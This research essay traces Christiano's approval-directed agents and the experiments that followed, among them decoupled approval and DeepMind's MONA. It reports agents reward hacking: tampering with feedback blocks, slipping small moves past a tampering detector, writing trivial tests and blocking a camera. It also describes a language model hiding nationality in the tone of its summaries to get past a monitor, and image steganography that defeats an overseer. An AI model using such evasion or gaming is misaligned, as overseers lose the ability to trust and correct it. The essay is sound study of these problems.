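In a 2016 LessWrong discussion of AlphaGo, Wei Dai asked another participant which approaches to safe AI MIRI should consider besides its own. Dai said Christiano's was the only other one he knew of that was "somewhat developed". Dai followed the subject closely, so this suggests that Christiano had few competitors. Dai was sceptical of Christiano's approach, though he added that he might be too sceptical about everything.

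Christiano asked Dai to explain. Christiano thought an AI only had to want to defer to people about philosophy and have a rough idea of how they would like to reflect and how to handle uncertainty in the meantime. Dai thought even this would be very hard. Someone would have to train an AI to defer without falling for wrong but persuasive arguments, and ALBA's first agent, less capable than a person, would then have to help train the next. He suspected that nobody could do this.

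Christiano expected a working method to be usable by about as many people as could learn to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. He thought most users would trust trained staff to oversee an AI for them, like the people who trained Facebook's assistant M. Dai objected that users who couldn't control the AI might lose their property to those who could, and might prefer a less safe AI that promised to serve them directly. Christiano replied that people already depend on cars, software and investments they don't understand, and that anyone who uses an AI system is at the mercy of its developer, whether or not the developer also employs overseers.

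Christiano and Dai also disagreed about whether an AI needs to be good at philosophy to know when to ask for help. Christiano imagined an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks 100 times faster than he does, and he didn't expect this employee to have trouble deferring to him. Dai asked how the employee would recognise a philosophical problem, especially one that nobody had identified yet.

Dai's example was an AI that receives an offer to merge with another AI. The message contains a new, supposedly safer and more efficient design, arguments that the terms are fair, and a claim that the AI's bargaining position is getting worse every second. The AI can't find a flaw, but it isn't sure that its user would consider the deal fair after thinking about it, so it asks for guidance. It also warns the user not to read the arguments, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might damage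 the user's judgement.

The speed of Christiano's imaginary employee shows how serious the time pressure could be. If the AIs think 100 times faster than people, a competitor gains the equivalent of 100 hours, or about four days, for each hour the user spends thinking.

Christiano thought training could remove much of this pressure. If the AI can learn good enough answers to philosophical questions, people can supply their views during training, when nothing is urgent. If it can't, he thought the time pressure would be hard to avoid with any design. But people can only prepare an AI for questions they anticipate, or ones similar enough that it can work out what they would say. Dai doubted that anyone could predict all the urgent questions, and Christiano agreed. Christiano also said he hadn't previously thought of bargaining skill as a competitive advantage, and wanted to think about it more.

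Dai later described himself as more pessimistic than both Christiano and MIRI in two respects. The first was how much help people need to answer philosophical questions correctly. He thought MIRI recognised that people need a lot of help but underestimated how hard it would be to provide. Christiano's proposals had moved from a person thinking in a protected simulation, in 2012, to people who might have to deal with hostile messages from superintelligent machines. Dai also thought that a procedure for extrapolating people's values would probably take decades of work even after someone found a workable approach. Theorists were still confused about how expected utility applies to bargaining, many decades after first proposing it.

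Dai's second objection was that Christiano and MIRI were both too optimistic about how well aligned AI could compete with unaligned AI. Christiano hoped only to match unaligned AI, while MIRI hoped to do better and so prevent it from growing out of control. Dai thought an AI that serves complicated human values is itself more complicated. For as long as it runs, attackers can try to deceive its human controller, and its designers have to check that each new version still respects values that nobody can write down. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips has neither problem.

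Christiano responded mainly by separating two tasks. Better philosophy would help people make good decisions, for example about how to weigh the risk of extinction against faster progress. AI control was meant to prevent machines from permanently distorting society's values, which he considered the largest existential risk by a fair margin. He thought a method that did both would be at most twice as good as one that did only the more important task. He compared urgent philosophical problems to destructive new technologies, which also make the future more dangerous without making AI control much less valuable. As for overhead, he conceded only that there would be some.

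This is a reasonable answer if people keep enough control to correct their philosophical mistakes later. The merger offer is difficult because they could lose that control through one mistake. Dai wanted more people to look for other approaches, particularly ones that didn't depend on the same assumptions, but he didn't conclude that Christiano or MIRI should stop.

### What MIRI took from the posts

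The clearest evidence of adoption is MIRI's machine-learning agenda of 2016. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe eight research topics and thank Christiano for "seeding many of the initial ideas". They single out two topics, robust human imitation and informed oversight, as strongly influenced by him. They also cite six of his blog posts:

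| Post | Date | What the agenda uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| *Mimicry and Meeting Halfway* | 19 September 2015 | The case for imitating a trusted person |
| *Abstract approval-direction* | 28 November 2015 | The case for approval as an objective |
| *Scalable AI control* | 5 December 2015 | The requirement that safety methods keep working as systems improve |
| *Active Learning for Opaque, Powerful Predictors* | 3 January 2016 | A way to detect ambiguous training examples |
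| *Approval-directed algorithm learning* | 21 February 2016 | The case for approval as an objective |
| *The Informed Oversight Problem* | 1 April 2016 | The problem itself and a possible solution |

In robust human imitation, the system's objective is to do what a trusted person would have done after some time to think. If it achieves this perfectly, the outcome should be no worse than if that person had had the system's abilities. Taylor and colleagues ask for a measurable score that rises whenever the imitation improves and doesn't reward harmful ways of learning about the person, such as operating on their brain.

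They turn this into a precise problem. In each round, a system A receives a question *x* and has to give the answer *y* that a particular person would. It can learn from many of that person's earlier answers, (*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂) and so on. The researchers want a guarantee that A eventually gives good answers reliably. A high average isn't enough, because a system right 99.9% of the time still makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million answers.

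One possible way to teach A to imitate a person uses a second system, B, which is trained to distinguish A's answers from the person's. A is trained to produce answers that B cannot distinguish. But if B can judge only grammar, and not content, A will only learn to write grammatical sentences. Taylor and colleagues also doubted that imitation would work for difficult jobs. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed model of the engineer's mind, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. This resembles the argument about planning that Taylor and Christiano had discussed.

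Informed oversight is more directly about approval-directed agents. Taylor and colleagues present the idea that a person's approval might be fairly easy to turn into a safe objective, and connect it to TAMER, a 2009 framework in which a learner seeks short-term human approval. They point out that the approach depends on whether the overseer can judge what the agent does.

The main example is a system that writes novels. It may be much less intelligent than its human overseer, but it can copy an existing book and change the wording just enough to defeat a text search. A person who compared the two books would notice the copying immediately, but the overseer doesn't know which book to look for.

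A second example shows that more intelligence may not help at all. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't sending secret messages to system C. A can hide a message in the last binary digit of each colour value, where a change is invisible. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with three colour values per pixel has room for

1,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 3,000,000 bits

or 375,000 bytes, which is enough for a short novel. A encrypts the message so that only C can read it. The encrypted digits look random, and so do the last digits of an innocent picture, so B has no effective way to distinguish them however clever it is. B would have to know something about how A made the picture.

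Christiano had suggested training the agent to produce a report *r* along with each action *a*. For the novel, *r* could be a list of the books it borrows from. The agent has to earn credit for an informative report even when the report lowers the action's score. Otherwise it does best by leaving out the book it copied. According to Taylor and colleagues, nobody knew how to train a system to balance good actions against informative reports, or what kind of report would also reveal hidden messages and unforeseen offences.

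MIRI's researchers adopted the problems Christiano raised more than his solutions. They treated approval as a plausible objective and made its main weakness a research topic.

### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al.) brought a related problem to a wider audience in June 2016. Its six authors, including Christiano, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to discuss accidents in terms of ordinary machine learning because they thought scenarios about superintelligence often led to needless speculation. They listed five problems that researchers could start experimenting on, and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot.

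One of the five is scalable oversight. Suppose the robot's real objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting its work. Nobody has time to do this after every attempt, so training has to rely mostly on quick checks, such as whether the user looks pleased or dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that learns only from the quick checks may sweep the dirt under a rug.

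Amodei and colleagues describe semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which was also part of ALBA, as a possible solution. They say in a footnote that their discussion draws heavily on an informal essay by one of them, from Christiano's blog. If an agent makes 1,000 attempts and sees the reward for a random 10%, it could learn from those 100 and ignore the other 900, but this would be slow. The aim is to use the other 900 as well and learn almost as fast as if it saw all 1,000 rewards.

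To do this, the agent can learn which easily obtained signals predict the real reward and when they stop predicting it. The robot might find that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of a full inspection, and later that checking for dirt predicts the answer. Hiding the dirt would break this connection, so a robot trying to earn the real reward has a reason not to do it. Amodei and colleagues thought that rare but reliable judgements, like the full inspection, might also encourage the agent to communicate openly, since it benefits from any easily obtained feedback that helps it predict them.

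They proposed starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, with rewards in only a random 10% of episodes. The next step would be Atari games in which the agent learns from a few direct rewards and the score on the screen. Researchers could make this harder by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one, to test whether it still pursues the real score.

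A few hours of inspection is very similar to Hugh considering an action at length, and in both cases the agent has to anticipate a careful judgement that it rarely receives. But the differences matter for safety:

| | Approval-directed agent | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | A proposed action | In the robot example, the finished work |
| What the agent tries to maximise | The expected rating of its next action | Its reward over all episodes |
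| Why oversight is difficult | The person may not be able to judge the action | Careful judgement is too expensive to use often |
| Help for the overseer | Other agents, including earlier versions | No AI assistants |

An agent that maximises its reward over a whole episode may choose an early action to make a later inspection go well, even if the user wouldn't approve of that action. The cleaning robot could spend its first hour hiding rubbish where it expects nobody to look. Scalable oversight also assumes that a careful inspection gives the right answer. Taylor and colleagues distinguished it in the same way from informed oversight, which deals with systems that are complex and may be deceptive, even if feedback is easy to get.

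Two other suggestions in the paper resemble Christiano's designs more closely. In one, a top-level agent delegates a task to other agents, which delegate parts of it in turn, much as copies of Hugh do in HCH. Amodei and colleagues noted that the helpers' goals might then pose the same problem for the top-level agent that an AI's goals pose for people. The other suggestion is a reward function that is itself an agent and, like B in the 2015 protocol, looks for cases that the learner rates highly but a person would not. They added that this agent would have to be more powerful than the learner in some subtle sense, as ALBA also requires of its overseers.

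### Neglect or close disagreement?

The proposals could be seen as neglected. The grant was small, the comment threads were short, and Christiano co-wrote one of the two agendas, which makes that agenda weaker evidence of independent interest than MIRI's.

The organisations that funded the work said little about it publicly. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's programme, and Dario Amodei sat on the panel that reviewed the proposals. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) does not assess Christiano's project, because staff mostly avoided naming projects that criticism might harm. They thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more were promising enough to consider funding directly. Another eight grants went to people and groups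 in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway. The update does not indicate whether Christiano's project was in any of these groups.

The evidence about other researchers is indirect. Taylor and colleagues thank Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. Amodei and colleagues thank Toby Ord, also from the institute, and many prominent machine-learning researchers, including Shane Legg, Peter Norvig and Ilya Sutskever, for detailed feedback. Their help shows that well-known researchers outside the AI risk community had considered a version of one of Christiano's problems by the middle of 2016, but it doesn't show whether they had read his blog or what they thought of approval-directed agents. There is too little evidence to say whether machine-learning researchers in general ignored the original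 proposals or never encountered them.

People already working on AI risk gave the proposals detailed attention. Yudkowsky and Dai wrote long, specific objections, and Taylor tried to state MIRI's case well enough for Christiano to answer it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and LaVictoire, three of the four authors on MIRI's agenda, had discussed difficulties with his designs in detail, but the agenda still included two of his problems in its list of eight.

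## Experiments that trained systems on approval

People had trained simple agents on human ratings, as in TAMER, for years before Christiano wrote about approval-direction. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, did the same with the kind of neural networks that had learned to play Atari games.

### Learning from human comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to give each moment a predicted reward, so that the clip people preferred usually had the higher total. If the two totals are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the network's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first clip is

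exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

so totals of 2 and 1 give about 73%. Meanwhile, the agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much predicted reward as it could. It never saw the task's real score.

The agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task. They did less well on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. Some matched or beat agents trained on the real score, but the one playing *Qbert* never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

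People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. This is good evidence that a learner can infer a person's judgements from a small sample, as Christiano had assumed, at least when the person can see at a glance whether the behaviour is good. The experiments also bore out his warning in *Efficient feedback* that people can't collect one set of scores and reuse it. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, the agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

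### Adding up ratings

An agent trained in this way isn't approval-directed. Like the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, it maximises a total over many steps, so it has a reason to take actions that improve its later ratings. Suppose an office robot takes two actions and an overseer rates each one. For its first action, it can either wipe a desk or move a screen so that the overseer sees only the clean half of the room. For its second, it sweeps the floor badly in either case.

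| First action | Rating of first action | Rating of the sweeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a desk | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Move the screen | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

A robot that maximises the total moves the screen. An approval-directed robot compares only 0.6 with 0.4, so it wipes the desk.

Many reinforcement learners multiply later rewards by a discount *γ* between 0 and 1, and approval-direction corresponds to a *γ* of 0. With the discount, the totals are 0.6 + 0.5*γ* for wiping and 0.4 + *γ* for moving the screen, so the robot moves the screen whenever *γ* is above 0.4.

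An overseer who realised what the screen was for could rate moving it 0. The total would fall to 1.0, and even the first robot would wipe the desk. So ordinary training can work if the overseer notices the trick and penalises it heavily enough. Approval-direction requires less of her because she only has to prefer wiping a desk to moving the screen, but it fails if she is fooled into preferring the screen.

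The 2017 experiments didn't test this difference, because the agents had no way to influence the people who judged them.

### Amplification with a program in place of Hugh

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first experiments on amplification. They used five toy problems with exact answers, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A short program took the place of the human expert. It couldn't answer hard questions, but it could split them into easier ones.

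In one problem, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the agent has to find where an item ends up after, for example, 12 applications of the rule. The program uses a copy of the agent to find where the item is after six applications, and then to find where an item starting from that position is after six more. The program can look up a single application directly, so it can work out two or three applications without the agent's help. The agent learns those answers first, which lets the program work out four to seven applications, and so on up to 63.

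The agent copied the answers that the program reached with the agent's help. It learned all five tasks almost as fast as an agent trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Each task needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations from the program of how to split questions, because another network learned to imitate them, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

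The agent had no outside standard like the rules of Go, which Yudkowsky had thought AlphaGo depended on. The experiments therefore show that an agent can keep improving by training on answers it helped produce. But the program split questions using a method designed so that anyone who followed it without mistakes would get the right answer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems, which was the main point in dispute. The agent also learned by imitation, whereas ALBA was supposed to use reinforcement learning on an overseer's scores.

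### Feedback that an agent can tamper with

DeepMind ran the first of these experiments to build explicitly on Christiano's approval posts. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D building. The agent received feedback through two blocks in the same building, and the distance between them encoded the score. It could therefore collect apples or push the blocks to give itself a better score.

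Rating each action alone doesn't fully remove the incentive to push the blocks, because a push can change its own rating. Uesato and colleagues dealt with this by "decoupling" the action taken from the action rated. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that rating.

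Suppose that collecting apples deserves an approval of 1, pushing the blocks deserves 0, and a push adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. An agent that asks about the action it takes gets 1 for collecting and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. If it draws the two actions separately and pushes with probability *q*, the average scores are

Asking about collecting: 1 + 10*q*

Asking about pushing: 0 + 10*q*

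Collecting stays ahead by 1 whatever *q* is, and the agent learns to collect apples.

This is very close to Christiano's 2014 reply about hacking Hugh, except that the hacked Hugh rated the hack itself especially highly. Uesato and colleagues proved their result only for tampering that raises every score by the same amount. They thought this assumption was too strong for many real settings, but suspected the method might still work if the agent rarely tried actions that raise their own scores.

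The table shows how the agents did in the main task.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

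The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its tampering in 6% of episodes was probably mostly accidental. The two approval-trained agents in the table used a different learning algorithm from the ordinary agent. With an algorithm closer to the ordinary agent's, training on approval of the action taken led to tampering in 26% of episodes, and decoupling reduced this to 12%.

Most of the improvement came from rating actions one at a time. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for one. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

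The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so this overseer could identify the best actions. Uesato and colleagues also assumed accurate approval in their proofs. They cite earlier systems that learned Atari *Bowling* and simple *Minecraft* levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but the people giving it could easily judge what they saw.

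### MONA

The most direct test of approval-direction so far is from Google DeepMind. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a method in which the agent is short-sighted in training but learns from the approval of an overseer who thinks ahead. They say that Christiano's 2014 proposal had a similar aim, and they turn that aim into something they can test.

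In state *s*, a MONA agent learns to take the action *a* with the highest value of

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

where *r*ᴵ is any immediate reward from the task and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with what comes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards the agent actually goes on to receive. Under MONA, those later rewards don't affect the training of the earlier action, so a plan gets credit only if the overseer can see that it is a good one.

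MONA is meant to prevent "multi-step reward hacking", in which an agent gets a high score through an unwanted plan of at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each one, they used the same scores for both methods and changed only how far back a later score could affect the training of earlier actions.

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solves small programming problems. It writes ten tests, and another model scores whether they are correct. It then writes a program and gets a score for how many of its own tests the program passes. Neither score measures whether the tests cover the problem properly. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it would otherwise have had too little left to learn.

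Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the program's score also reinforced the choice of tests. After about 500 training steps, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Such programs scored high in training but did badly on proper tests that the model hadn't seen. The MONA model scored lower in training but wrote more varied tests and better programs, including one that actually sorted the list.

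In the second environment, the same model assesses invented loan applications. It first rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The model then accepts or rejects the loan on the basis of the rewritten text alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicts the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most

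0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did better than this, and the monitor almost never flagged it. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one case it described a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same income and expenses left "very little disposable income". Switching nationalities across the applications greatly reduced this model's score but did not change the MONA model's score of about 0.4.

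The third environment is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It is supposed to push in one box, and a camera then sees the box and ends the episode. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and MONA agents didn't. When a neural network started out blocking the camera every time, training it with MONA removed the behavior. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

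### What the overseer may look at

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at her approval. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model decide on the loan from each summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because a slanted summary led the copy to the profitable decision. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action seems like a good idea without looking at how it turned out. This is another problem with letting Hugh judge in hindsight, in addition to the one Oesterheld had already found.

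Expert help can cause a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without telling her why. She would then reward a trick she didn't understand. An overseer who relies on AI assistants, as in the 2015 protocol, therefore needs them to give accurate predictions and explain them.

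The overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in the grid experiment, agents did the task less reliably. Letting them plan a few steps ahead restored much of their performance, and even with large errors, they did well at some planning length without blocking the camera.

### What MONA costs

A MONA agent won't learn plans whose value the overseer can't see, even very good ones. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find it difficult or impossible to produce a move like AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at the time. Christiano accepted the same limit in 2014.

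The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer can predict exactly how well things would go if the agent took a given action and she then took over. An agent that always takes the action she rates highest does at least as well as she would alone. This standard result in reinforcement learning supports Christiano's view that judging actions can produce better behaviour than copying a person, but it assumes perfect estimates, which no real overseer has.

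The experiments give little evidence of how much performance developers would lose by using MONA in practice. The MONA agents earned lower training scores in the two language-model tasks, but mainly because they missed the reward for cheating. None of the three environments had a brilliant plan that the overseer would fail to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still notice and fix most reward hacking. They developed it for systems that people can no longer check.

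MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could look at its tests and write a program that just lists the expected answers. Telling users what they want to hear can also be a one-step trick. The agent still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is, which was the main objection on LessWrong in 2014. The researchers propose keeping each step small enough to judge, but they don't know how small that would have to be for a system much more capable than people.

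The MONA researchers chose environments that reward cheating, but agents don't always learn to cheat in such environments. In a fourth environment, which the researchers left out of the main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other, including one hidden in the size of the opening bid, but they ended up competing normally. They also competed normally under MONA.

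### Learned approval in the camera task

The grid experiment used approval computed from a solution the researchers already had. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this with approval that a program had to learn from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have. In the MONA team's released data, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never did this, and it did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath took these figures from the released files without retraining the agents, so they aren't an independent replication.

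With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that rarely completes the task properly has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether MONA stays safe when the overseer is imperfect. With longer training, the agent might become competent, or it might start to cheat.

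### Approval for written reasoning

Internal approval-direction is easier to try now that language models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary words, so an overseer can score it. But a model could learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable and no longer reflects what drives its decisions.

The loan experiment is a small example. The summary is the model's reasoning about the application, and the monitor reads all of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the summaries passed the monitor, but the applicant's nationality decided the outcome. At first the model slanted the summaries in a way that any copy of it would respond to. Later in training it became better than an untrained copy at reading its own summaries, so part of the message was now in a code that the untrained copy couldn't read.

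The experiment shows that a model can learn to get information past a monitor when a later reward depends on it, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers reversed the monitor's score by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the model still conveyed nationality through tone instead of stating it. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to discuss nationality before this training began.

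Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the behavior that survives is the behavior the monitor can't detect. For example, an agent meant to make money might start sending out malicious software. A scanner might catch the software at first, but an agent trained against the scanner could learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They advise developers who train on a monitor's score not to let rewards from later steps influence the monitored step, unless the developers can accept some hidden reasoning.

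This advice favours Christiano's version, in which the overseer rates each step of reasoning on its own merits and the agent isn't rewarded for the step's eventual results. The MONA model was trained in roughly this way, and its summaries stayed neutral. But the model writes those summaries for others to read, and the researchers didn't score the calculations inside the network, so Christiano's 2016 question about whether feedback can shape those calculations directly is still open.

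### Claims that still lack a test

The claim with the best experimental support is that an agent has less reason to manipulate later ratings if training scores each action alone. Both DeepMind teams found this, with different agents and different ways of cheating. None of these experiments tested the harder claim that a person can judge the actions of a more capable system. In the tampering and grid experiments, the approval came from an overseer that already knew how to do the task. In the two language-model tasks, the main overseer was a fixed version of the model being trained.

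The experiments also don't include an overseer who gets stronger with help from the agents she has trained. The 2018 work on amplification had several rounds of improvement, but no person and no approval scores. MONA had approval scores but only one round. An experiment with both approval scores and several rounds would show whether small errors in approval grow from one generation of agents to the next. It would also be a first test of the ALBA argument that each trustworthy overseer can train the next one.

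These experiments did not test Christiano's claims about deference, because none of the agents received a request to switch off or to accept a new design or overseer. An experimenter could add such a request to the grid or the programming task fairly easily, for example by having the overseer tell the agent to stop just before it earns its reward.
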